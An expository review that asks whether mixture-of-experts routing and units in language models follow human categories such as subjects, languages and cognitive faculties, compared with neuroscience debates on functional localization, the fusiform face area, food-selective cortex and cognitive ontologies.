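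But document boundaries also reflect human judgement. Someone decided which paragraphs belonged in the same article, usually because readers expect a text to keep to its topic. EMO learns from millions of these decisions. When an author combines subjects, as in a history of vaccination, training pushes medical and historical vocabulary towards the same pool.

It is unclear how much it matters where authors choose to end their documents, because neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic anyway. One test would be to cut the training text every few hundred tokens, ignoring the real boundaries. If similar topics still emerged, the continuity of ordinary writing would matter more than the boundaries. Mixing sentences from unrelated documents should remove the effect in either case.

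People also supply categories when they use the model. To extract a physics group, someone has to provide physics questions, though one prompt with a few worked examples is enough. EMO can form topics without labels, but its match with exam subjects depends partly on a person asking for those subjects.

### Experts with assigned datasets

An older approach is to decide in advance what each expert will handle. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), every training document has one of eight labels, and all its tokens go to the expert for that label. This division is too rigid for text that fits no single label, and the model did better on such text when it could combine experts at inference.

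In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) first assigned subjects to experts, then let a router adjust the division. They made three copies of Llama 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original into a model with four experts per layer and trained it on all the data, with a new router that picked two experts per token.

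The experts only partly kept their assigned subjects. Programming questions went mostly to the Code expert and factual questions to the Wikipedia expert. Competition mathematics relied more on the Math expert, but school mathematics problems often went to the Code expert and the original model. The researchers suggest that the school problems need common sense and simple arithmetic more than advanced mathematics.

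Without load balancing, the router used the Math expert heavily and the Code expert hardly at all. Adding load balancing made the Code expert the most used on both code and mathematics. The subject of an expert's training data therefore doesn't reliably predict what the expert does in the finished model, even when people chose that data.

Training the code copy separately lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5 to 29.9. The combined model recovered and averaged 47.9 over all the tests, compared with 47.3 for a model that started from four identical copies and used slightly more computing. Assigning subjects thus did no harm overall, but its advantage was small.

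Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried blending, in which each expert got a quarter of each of the four networks. After a short period of joint training, the blended model's average score was 22.2, compared with 34.7 for the unblended model. The gap may come from cutting up trained networks rather than from mixing subjects, because a token sent to two blended experts uses only half of each original network. The result is therefore weak evidence about experts that learn a mixture from the start.

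*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates experts by data owner so that organisations can contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each owner trains an expert alongside a frozen public one, which keeps the experts compatible without training them together afterwards. The seven datasets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit.

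The router's row for an expert starts as the average of numerical summaries of documents from its dataset:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ E(document)

E is a separate network that turns a document into a list of numbers, and N is the number of documents in the sample. Multiplying a hidden state by rᵢ gives a rough measure of how much the token's context resembles that dataset. Each owner adjusts the row rᵢ during training.

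In the finished model, text from a domain tended to activate the matching expert, and removing the news expert hurt news writing but had little effect on other tasks. The public expert was active on all kinds of text, and different layers used different combinations of experts. Performance improved as the model used more experts per token, up to four of its eight.

In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, higher than the 46.3 scored by a mixture of experts that had unrestricted access to the data and used the same amount of computing. The unrestricted model scored 51.5 when it had twice the computing and saw as much data as FlexOlmo. On code, this stronger version scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo scored 17.3.

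FlexOlmo's categories are also only partly subjects. The same chemistry could appear in an academic paper, a textbook or a Reddit thread, and a different expert would be trained on each. These are human categories, but they depend on who holds the text as much as on what it is about.

### How many tokens should follow a label

Falke and colleagues tested the limits of assigning experts to subjects with a reference router that reserved four of 32 experts for each of eight languages. It beat every learned router when only about half of the tokens had to go to their language's experts. To choose those tokens, the team trained a small network to guess a token's language. The network was right 79% of the time, and the team selected the tokens it guessed correctly with the most confidence.

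They then measured how closely learned routers came to the reference, using a score they call routing purity:

(1/n) Σ (largest share of expert i's tokens that come from one language)

The purity score covers only tokens that clearly belong to a language. An expert whose tokens are 70% Thai and 30% Hindi contributes 0.7, and one that handles all eight languages equally contributes 0.125. Weaker balancing raised purity but left some experts underused. Balancing over more text reduced this trade-off, and the models that had high purity and used their experts evenly generally made the best predictions.

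So a human division can improve a model if it applies to the right tokens. School subjects would probably suit a smaller share of tokens than these languages do. The team chose languages with different scripts so that a single token would reveal its category, but biology and law share most of their everyday English words. The advantage may also be hard to detect on ordinary training data. When the team trained the same small models on a standard mixture of text, prediction error no longer followed the purity results.

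### A penalty for routing subjects alike

Instead of reserving experts, a developer can reward the router for treating subjects differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, average the router's probabilities over each labelled domain and compare every pair of domains. For biology and law, with averages b and l and midpoint m, the difference is

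D = ½ Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ lᵢ log(lᵢ/mᵢ)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical lists. Training adds a penalty of −log D, averaged over all pairs, so the penalty is high when two domains use the same experts. With two experts, it works like this:

| Biology's probabilities | Law's probabilities | D | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
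| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.4 |

If the two subjects are equally common, both experts carry the same load in every row. The new penalty therefore doesn't have to conflict with load balancing over a whole batch.

The team, at Alibaba, trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics. One version used just those three labels. Another used 49, made up of 24 topics in English, the same number in Chinese, and mathematics. The average scores over seven exams were:

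| Total parameters | No penalty | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

Finer labels gave better results at every model size, and training slowed by only about 2% in the largest model. With 49 labels, the gains were 0.78, 0.67 and 1.06 points from the smallest model to the largest, which is weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit grows with size. Half of the largest model's gain came from one science exam, and its MMLU score didn't change. The method also lowered the error in predicting text, which is better evidence that the labels did no harm.

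It is less clear that the experts came to follow subjects. The researchers shuffled the router's rows in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts, and predictions generally worsened more in the models with the new penalty. Their experts were therefore less interchangeable, but this could also be true of experts that specialised in verbs or commas. Maps of expert use showed clearer separation between domains, but they compared only English, Chinese and mathematics, so they can't show whether health separated from law within one language.

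The 49 labels also make a questionable distinction between medicine in English and medicine in Chinese, which the penalty pushes apart as different domains. Standard models bring them closer together in their middle layers, and they tend to understand a language better when they route it more like English. Scores on the Chinese exams rose slightly, so there is no sign of damage, but the models scored so close to chance that any damage would be unlikely to show.

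### Modules copied from the brain

Developers can also train experts to follow mental faculties rather than school subjects. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a trained language model into four experts named after brain networks. The team's poster lists them as Language, Logic, Social and World. Further training in stages then pushed each expert towards its role.

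According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, removing an expert caused large drops on tests of its own domain, and sending tokens to the Social expert instead of the Logic expert changed the model's answers accordingly. The model matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests, so the imposed division did no obvious harm. Removing the least relevant expert, such as the Social expert for mathematics, raised scores. On some tests, however, the published figures use the best result from removing one expert or none. A score chosen this way can't be lower than the original, so some of the gain may come from picking the best result.

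The team also checked the experts with localisers, which are pairs of tasks that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. The localiser for language picked out units in the Language expert. The localiser for the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions active in many kinds of difficult task, mostly picked out units in the Logic expert. But in the 2025 version of the study, the localiser for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, didn't pick out the Social expert. The researchers attribute this to the small number of test items. Or the Social expert may have learned something broader than reasoning about beliefs, such as the language of social situations.

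A model can develop similar divisions without named modules. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with a topographic objective, which places units on a simulated surface and encourages neighbours to respond alike. Nobody assigned a faculty to any part of the surface, but localisers found groups of units for language, demanding tasks and theory of mind.

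The groups differ greatly in selectivity, which the study measures by d′, the gap between the average responses to two kinds of question, in units of their typical spread. The d′ was 0.54 for demanding tasks and 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.15 means that a question about beliefs would produce a stronger response than the other kind about 54% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The statistical test still gave p < 0.001 because it covered 598 units, most of which showed a difference in the same direction.

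The topographic model therefore provides stronger evidence for a division between language and demanding reasoning than for a separate social faculty. Its divisions formed without faculty labels, but researchers searched for them with localiser tasks that neuroscientists had designed around existing categories. The same surface could contain a group of units with some other role that these tasks were not designed to find.

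## Brain regions that respond to one category

Functional localization is the claim that particular brain regions perform particular mental functions. Neuroscientists have debated it for two centuries, so they have had much longer than AI researchers to learn what different kinds of evidence can show. The best-known case is a small region that responds to faces, and researchers still disagree about what it is for.

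### Gall's faculties and Broca's patients

Around 1800, the German physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, such as courage, vanity and love of one's children, and assigned each to its own part of the brain. He believed that a strong faculty enlarged its part and pushed the skull outwards, so the bumps on a head revealed a person's character. Gall took many of his faculties from everyday words for character, then looked for heads that matched them. His theory became known as phrenology. It failed because the shape of the skull doesn't reflect the size of the brain parts beneath it in this way, and because its supporters explained away cases that didn't fit.

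Better evidence came from injuries. In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who seemed to understand much of what people told him but could say little except "tan". After he died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe, and a second patient with similar problems had damage in much the same place. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) suggests that striking cases like these are partly why scientists came to study language separately from memory.

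Unlike measurements of brain activity, an injury can show that a person needs a region for some ability. But injuries are often large, and they cut connections that only pass through the damaged area. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability may also just have been the harder of the two. Neurologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A, since difficulty alone can't explain both cases.

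### The face area

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) made it possible to study healthy people. It tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels. Blood oxygen rises where neurons are active, and a typical voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, an area of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces than for objects. The researchers located this area separately in each person, then tested it with new comparisons. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, which contain similar patches of light and dark. It also responded more to faces than to houses, so it wasn't responding to just any set of similar objects, and more to faces than to hands, so it wasn't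 responding to just any body part.

Each comparison ruled out only one alternative, so a region could still seem specialised for faces because nobody had tested the other things it responds to. In *Response Properties of the Human Fusiform Face Area*, Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (2000) tested a range of face-like pictures. The area responded as strongly to cat and cartoon faces as to human faces, but much more weakly to eyes shown alone. Its category is close to what people mean by "face", including loose uses of the word.

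Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in a review also titled *The fusiform face area*, concluded that face perception has its own cortical network, shared with few if any other functions. In the terms used earlier for AI models, this would be a matching split.

### Information about faces elsewhere

In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea that each category belongs to one brain region. They showed people faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures, and compared patterns of activity across many voxels instead of looking for the strongest response. *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, a paper on software for such analyses, explains that the pattern for a category extended into areas that responded most to other categories.

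Suppose three voxels respond to shoes with strengths of 1, 3 and 2, and to chairs with 3, 1 and 2. Both averages are 2, so comparing them shows no difference. But if a new picture produces 2.8, 1.3 and 2, it probably shows a chair. Similarly, an area that responds weakly to faces can still have a distinctive pattern for them.

This is strong evidence that information about faces is widespread, but it doesn't show that every area with the information helps people recognise faces. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, for example, researchers tried to tell from the brain activity of 16 participants which of eight faces each participant was seeing, and which of four occupations the person in the picture had. They could identify the occupation more often than chance from activity in early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see (p = 0.019, not corrected for the number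 of tests).

Early visual cortex is not thought to be specialised for recognising occupations. With only eight faces, those that shared an occupation may also have shared some detail of shape or shading, or the information may have come from other areas that had recognised the person. Petro, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding face categories in diagnostic subregions of primary visual cortex*, also looked for face categories in the parts of early visual cortex that process the eyes and mouth. A smile and a frightened mouth have different edges, so activity there should contain some information about expression even if the area does nothing specific to faces.

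A brain region carries information about X if an observer can work out X from the region's activity. It is for X only if the rest of the brain also uses that activity, and disrupting it harms X more than other abilities. The same distinction applies to a language model's hidden state and the router that reads it.

Failing to find information in a brain area is also weak evidence that the area lacks it. In the occupation study, activity in the face area didn't reveal which face a person was seeing, but the differences in activity could have been too fine for voxels to show. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, researchers trained artificial networks to reproduce the responses of one brain area each, then tested how well the networks' internal numbers could be used to tell individual faces apart. The network for the face area did better than the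 others, although its training included no face-recognition task. The area's responses therefore seem well suited to identifying faces, but the test can't show that people depend on them to do so.

### Faces or expertise

Most people are experts at faces, because they see thousands of them and have to tell individuals apart. They rarely need to tell one chair from another. The face area might therefore serve any category whose members a person has learned to distinguish. If so, its role would cut across subject categories, and its apparent preference for faces would reflect what most people practise.

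The expertise account predicts that the area will respond more to birds in birdwatchers and to cars in car enthusiasts, and some studies found this. According to *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research*, researchers have reported similar effects for chess, Digimon cartoon characters, and Greebles, artificial figures that volunteers learn to recognise in the laboratory.

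Nobody has experience of Greebles before the training, which makes them useful for testing the effect of expertise. However, they have a symmetrical body with parts that stick out in a face-like arrangement, so increased activation in the fusiform face area could reflect either expertise or likeness to faces. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* still treated this question as open in 2023.

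Another argument for expertise comes from turning pictures upside down, which makes faces much harder to recognise but has less effect on most objects. An early study found that dog experts had similar trouble with upside-down dogs, which suggested that they looked at dogs the way people look at faces. *Beyond perceptual expertise*, a critical review, notes that a later attempt to repeat this result failed.

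Attention could also explain why the face area responds more strongly to birds in birdwatchers. They probably look at birds with more interest than other people do, which could raise activity in many visual areas. The stronger response therefore doesn't show that the face area recognises birds. Evidence that damage to the area makes birdwatchers worse at telling birds apart would be more convincing.

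The two accounts are partly compatible, since practice could explain how the area came to prefer faces even if adults now use it for little else. The accounts differ on how much the area now contributes to recognising other things.

### Injury and electrical stimulation

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury, a condition called prosopagnosia. Tong and colleagues note that these injuries often include the fusiform gyrus. Conversely, a man known as C.K. could recognise faces but had great difficulty with ordinary objects. These opposite patterns, called a double dissociation, are good evidence that recognising faces and recognising objects depend on partly different systems. They are weaker evidence about the face area itself, since few injuries damage only that area.

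Electrical stimulation is more precise. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes to disturb a small area for a few seconds. In a case Josef Parvizi and colleagues published in 2012, stimulating face-selective sites made a doctor's face appear to change shape to the patient, who reported little or no change in other objects.

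The effect of stimulation supports the view that activity in the area affects how people see faces, which neither fMRI nor pattern analysis can establish. But current can spread along connections, so other regions may contribute to the effect. Stimulation also tests only the perception of whatever the patient is looking at. To separate the face account from the expertise account, researchers would need to stimulate the area while an expert looks at something from their own field.

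### A category that came from the data

Almost all this work began with a category that somebody had decided to test. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, tried to avoid this. They used recordings of eight people who had each looked at between 5,445 and 10,000 photographs, and split the responses into components without telling the program what the photographs showed. In simplified notation, the response of voxel v to image s is

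rₛᵥ ≈ Σ aₛ꜀ w꜀ᵥ

where aₛ꜀ is how strongly component c responds to the image, w꜀ᵥ is how much the component contributes to the voxel, and neither can be negative. The sum runs over all the components.

Suppose half of a voxel's neurons respond only to faces and the other half only to food. If each group responds to its category with a strength of 4 and has a weight of 0.5, the voxel responds to each category with a strength of 2 and seems to have no preference. Other voxels contain the two groups in different proportions, so a program that compares thousands of voxels can separate the groups. Sparse autoencoders address a similar problem in language models.

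With this method, Khosla and colleagues found about 20 components in each person, five of which were consistent across people. Four of these matched the known categories of scenes, faces, bodies and text. The fifth responded to food, including pizza, broccoli and carrots. They found this pattern in four people, publicly registered their predictions, then confirmed them in the other four.

Food tends to have warm colours, round shapes and rich textures, so the researchers checked whether those properties could explain the component's response. After they removed the effects of several such properties, the correlation between the response and how prominent food was in the image was still 0.58. Blue or green food produced a stronger response than warm-coloured objects that weren't food. The researchers also trained a model to predict the component's response and ran it on 1.2 million other images.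 The 1,000 images with the highest predictions all contained food, and so did the top 1,000 when the images were in black and white.

Researchers who test a preset list of categories can miss a brain response even to a category on the list. In 1999, Downing and Kanwisher tested food and found no stronger response to food textures than to similar textures without food. Khosla's model later predicted a difference for those pictures. Averaging within voxels may have hidden the food response in the earlier study.

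Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, also found two food-selective regions in eight people. This result is less independent than it looks because, as Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) point out in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, three papers on the food response used the same collection of recordings. Khosla and colleagues did, however, repeat their result on a second dataset.

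The researchers named the component that the program found after looking at the images that produced the strongest responses, seeing food, and asking volunteers to rate food in the photographs. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes a different category, things to grasp and use, because tools and foods that people pick up produced similar responses. The photographs in the shared collection included scissors and cutlery, but none of the three earlier papers reported a response to tools. If "graspable" is the right description, the decomposition found a real division and the researchers labelled it with the closest familiar word.

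A data-driven search also depends on its data. If people had seen only landscapes and buildings, no method could have found a food component.

### Language and difficult tasks

Some of the strongest evidence for a specialised brain system concerns language. Researchers find the language network by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. The network lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that the network responds much less to music and arithmetic than to language. People with damage confined to this network have serious difficulty with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's thoughts can remain largely intact.

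*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports that the brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, with no distinct region for each, although linguistics treats them as separate categories. This overlap may partly reflect the coarseness of fMRI, since different neurons within a voxel could handle each.

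The multiple-demand network, which covers parts of the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, is more active for hard versions of a task than for easy ones, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. It is also active when people read computer code. These tasks don't share a school subject or a kind of material, although "effort" or "working memory" may come close to describing what they have in common.

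The multiple-demand network doesn't respond to every kind of difficulty. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) lists a study reporting that harder sentences predict more activity in the language network but not in the multiple-demand network. This supports a division between the two networks, and it means "difficult tasks" is too broad a description of what the multiple-demand network responds to.

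According to Hanna and colleagues, critics of the evidence for a separate language network say that the research relies too heavily on fMRI and that the form of language can't be separated from its use. Piai and colleagues describe results that make language harder to separate from memory. Three people with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus had no obvious language problems in standard tests, but they named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did and had particular trouble with less familiar words. People with a progressive language disorder also did worse on memory tests, even when the tests used pictures instead of words.

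An automated survey of fMRI studies that Piai and colleagues also discuss found a correlation of 0.37 between the brain maps for language and memory. Two functions can overlap on such a map while using different neurons, or the same neurons in different ways, so the correlation doesn't show that language and memory are one function. The patients provide better evidence of a connection, but it can't show whether word-finding uses the memory system itself or only something that both depend on. "Language" and "memory" may also be the wrong units to compare.

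### Artificial networks that separate faces from objects

A face area might have evolved in the brain because faces mattered to our ancestors. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary training could produce a similar division. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. When one network learned both tasks, it developed largely separate systems for them. Disabling the units that mattered most for one task harmed performance on that task much more than on the other.

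The design reserved no units for faces, but the training labels distinguished the tasks. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that the network had to choose among 1,714 individual people and 423 kinds of object. People had therefore decided that faces needed fine distinctions and objects only broad ones. The experiment shows that a network can keep two such tasks apart without instruction, but it can't show that a network would discover faces as a category from unlabelled pictures. The follow-up also found that a network trained on both tasks responded in a human-like way to objects that cause pareidolia, the illusion of seeing a face in something such as a socket.

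The topographic model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, which arranged its units without such labels, also developed a cluster of face-selective units. The cluster's responses to ten kinds of picture correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. Such categories are usually identified in people first, but the researchers also searched the model for groups that nobody had described in people. They found one for animals and one for natural landscapes, then used recordings of people watching films to confirm corresponding responses in the brain.

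### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the language test from neuroscience to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units that most clearly responded more strongly to the sentences. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is about 1,300 of 131,072 units. They then disabled these units in ten models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool" and repetitions of "fool". When the researchers instead disabled the same number of randomly chosen units, the model continued the sentence normally.

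Disabling even 0.125% of the units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The method was much less reliable for other abilities, finding specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social reasoning in four.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested the method for social and mathematical reasoning in 16 models, including five that process images. Disabling the selected units did not do significantly more harm than disabling random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units did the most harm. Disabling units selected with arithmetic also harmed social reasoning more than disabling units selected with stories about false beliefs. The tests used few examples, but the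 results give good reason to doubt that strong activity identifies the units a model needs.

The number of units disabled also matters, because disabling enough of them harms a model almost regardless of which ones are chosen. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units that respond to grammatical agreement, such as between "keys" and "are". Disabling 0.5% of units lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Disabling 5% lowered scores by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units.

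Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a task on its own. Circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with those for reasoning and facts, as the language-network account predicts, but they also overlapped little with each other. However, the language circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed reasoning tasks, so language tasks may share a method without sharing many components.

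### The strongest case for human-like modules

The best evidence so far comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item had two versions that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The importance of a neuron was approximately

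(z₁ − z₂) × G

where z₁ and z₂ are its activity on the two versions and G is how much a small change in that activity would affect the answer. A neuron with activity of 3 and 1 and an effect of 0.5 scores 1. One with activity of 3 on both versions scores zero, however active it is. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier tests, which selected units by activity alone.

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. If these are Jaccard similarities between sets of equal size, two tasks from different domains share about 6% of their neurons. Random sets would share 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate.

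They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons and measured the effect on other tasks.

| Neurons from | Loss of accuracy on the same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, the loss was 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it strongly affects the first figure. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain loss would be about 19%. Some tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of arithmetic in digits and in words, which makes shared neurons more likely.

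When a program grouped the tasks by their neurons alone, the groups closely matched the four domains. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain the groups. But the researchers chose the tasks to represent four known brain networks, and they acknowledge that many of them have never been tested in the brain. A different selection of tasks might produce different groups.

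These results are consistent with the weak subject specialisation of experts described earlier. Formal reasoning is a mental faculty that people use in physics, law and economics, so a model could separate it from social reasoning without separating those subjects. The six models also had no routed experts, and the divisions were between neurons within the same layers.

Languages separate less cleanly than Han's domains. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested Chinese and English units in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Only those five therefore showed a full double dissociation. The result also depended on how the researchers measured a unit's importance.

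Han and colleagues suggest that modules develop because they reduce interference. A detective story may require grammar, logic and an understanding of motives at once, and learning about one could disrupt the others if they all used the same neurons. An older explanation is that brains specialise because using fewer neurons saves energy. Training doesn't reward a language model for using fewer neurons, so saving energy can't be a necessary cause of specialisation.

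Interference doesn't always lead to modules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that the separate parts of small networks often didn't develop separate functions. The parts specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had very limited resources. This may help explain why language separates clearly from arithmetic, while biology and law, which overlap far more, don't separate clearly from each other.

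## Testing psychology's categories against brain data

Most brain-imaging studies take a category from psychology, such as attention, memory or emotion, and look for the brain regions responsible for it. When no region matches, the category may not be a single thing, or brain regions may do things that psychology has no word for. Researchers call the list of capacities into which people divide the mind a cognitive ontology, and they dispute whether its categories correspond to what brains do or only to how people talk.

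Psychologists don't agree on a list of mental categories. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, searched a collection of biomedical ontologies for "memory" and found more than 150 terms in 30 ontologies. Definitions of such basic terms sometimes conflicted. Piai and colleagues argue that psychologists invented or radically redefined "intelligence" and "personality" in the twentieth century and study "motivation" because it matters in Western culture. A category's recent or local origin weakens the assumption that the brain must have a part for it, but doesn't make the category wrong, since chemists had no word for oxygen until the eighteenth century.

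### Many regions and many functions

Psychology's categories are difficult to match to brain regions because one region can serve several functions and one function can use different regions. Neuroscientists call this a many-to-many mapping. For example, researchers often study the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, as a region for spatial attention, but it is also active in mathematics, cognitive control, social tasks and language, according to *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018). People who do the same working-memory task with different strategies use partly different parts of the brain, according to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025).

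There are at least three ways to explain why a brain region serves many functions. It might perform one operation that all the tasks need. It might contain several groups of neurons that a scanner can't separate, as probably happened with the response to food. Or the same neurons might do different things depending on which other regions are active. Only the third explanation implies a many-to-many mapping even at the level of neurons, and researchers usually can't distinguish the three from a brain scan alone.

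Some of the reported matches between brain and behaviour also never existed. One study linked political views to the volume of grey matter in two regions, but a later attempt to repeat this and several similar findings reproduced almost none of them. A bad category is therefore only one possible reason for a failed match.

### Reverse inference

An imaging experiment normally starts from a known task and measures which regions become active. Reverse inference runs the other way, from an active region to a mental process. For example, a researcher might see activity in the amygdala and conclude that the participants felt fear. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, warned that this reasoning is weak if the region is also active in many other tasks. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

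p(fear | active) = p(active | fear) × p(fear) / p(active)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear. What its activity says about fear still depends on two other numbers.

| Tasks that involve fear | Other tasks in which the region is active | Probability of fear if the region is active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |

In the first row, 8% of all tasks involve fear and activate the region, while 36% activate it without fear, so the probability of fear when the region is active is 8/44, or about 18%. That is 1.8 times the base rate of 10%. Researchers calculate the same kind of ratio for experts and subjects. In the second row, the region is much more selective, but inferring fear from activity is still wrong about one time in three.

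The last row has the same unselective region as the first. The inference looks better only because fear was common to begin with. In a database of published studies, how often fear appears depends on what researchers chose to investigate, so a popular topic can make a region look specialised.

Activity in a brain region can also help answer one question but not another. Varoquaux and colleagues give the example of the inferior temporal gyrus, on the lower side of the brain, which is more active when people recognise objects than in other tasks. Its activity doesn't help researchers tell whether the object was a face, so for that they have to look at the neighbouring fusiform gyrus.

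### What to do with categories that don't fit

Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that knowledge of the brain should constrain the list of mental functions. They proposed breaking familiar processes down into more basic operations. Suppose a region is active in mental arithmetic, in shifts of attention to the left and in comparing people's heights. All three tasks might require comparing positions along a line. That comparison would then be the region's one function, which none of the three original labels describes.

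Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls Price and Friston conservatives because they expect limited changes to psychology's categories to be enough. Moderates would go further and merge two capacities, or drop one from the list, on the basis of brain data. Radicals expect few one-to-one matches between the brain and anything like the present categories. Anderson's example of the radical approach is work by Poldrack's group, which used six unfamiliar psychological dimensions to predict patterns of brain activity.

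All these plans assume that brain data can settle whether two tasks use the same mechanism. Piai and colleagues describe an objection to this by Francken, Slors and Craver. No two brain events are identical, so researchers have to decide how much detail to ignore and where a mechanism ends. For example, retrieving a word and remembering an episode may look alike in blood flow but differ in electrical activity. To decide which measure counts, researchers fall back on their existing idea of what memory is, so they can't read the correct list of categories directly off a scan. A defender of revision might reply that this circularity doesn't have to stop progress, because researchers can start with a rough category, find that two tests of it disagree, and redraw it. Francken and colleagues themselves propose working back and forth in this way.

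Anderson thinks evolution rarely builds a new circuit for a new ability, so language and arithmetic had to reuse circuits that already did something else. On this account, two abilities differ less in which brain regions they use than in how those regions work together. The intraparietal sulcus fits this theory well, but so would a region that performs a single operation needed for many tasks. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart without an independent description of what the region does.

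The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and attributes functions to interacting networks whose member regions change with the situation. On this view, "is the amygdala for emotion?" has no good answer, because neither the region nor the category is the right unit. Selective brain damage is hard to explain on this view, since people can, for example, lose much of their language and keep their arithmetic. A network theory can allow for this by giving some regions far more weight than others, though that makes it closer to localisation than it first appears.

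The remaining position is to keep psychology's categories as they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Max Coltheart doubted that brain data had much to contribute to theories of the mind. Ozkirli and colleagues compare such theories to a description of Microsoft Word, which holds whether the program runs on Windows or on a Mac. Likewise, a theory of memory that correctly predicts what people forget might be right whatever the brain's anatomy. Huntington's disease shows that such predictions can skip the level of the brain. The number of repeats in a stretch of DNA correlates highly with the severity of the symptoms and with early death, but researchers can't reliably predict death from the affected brain areas.

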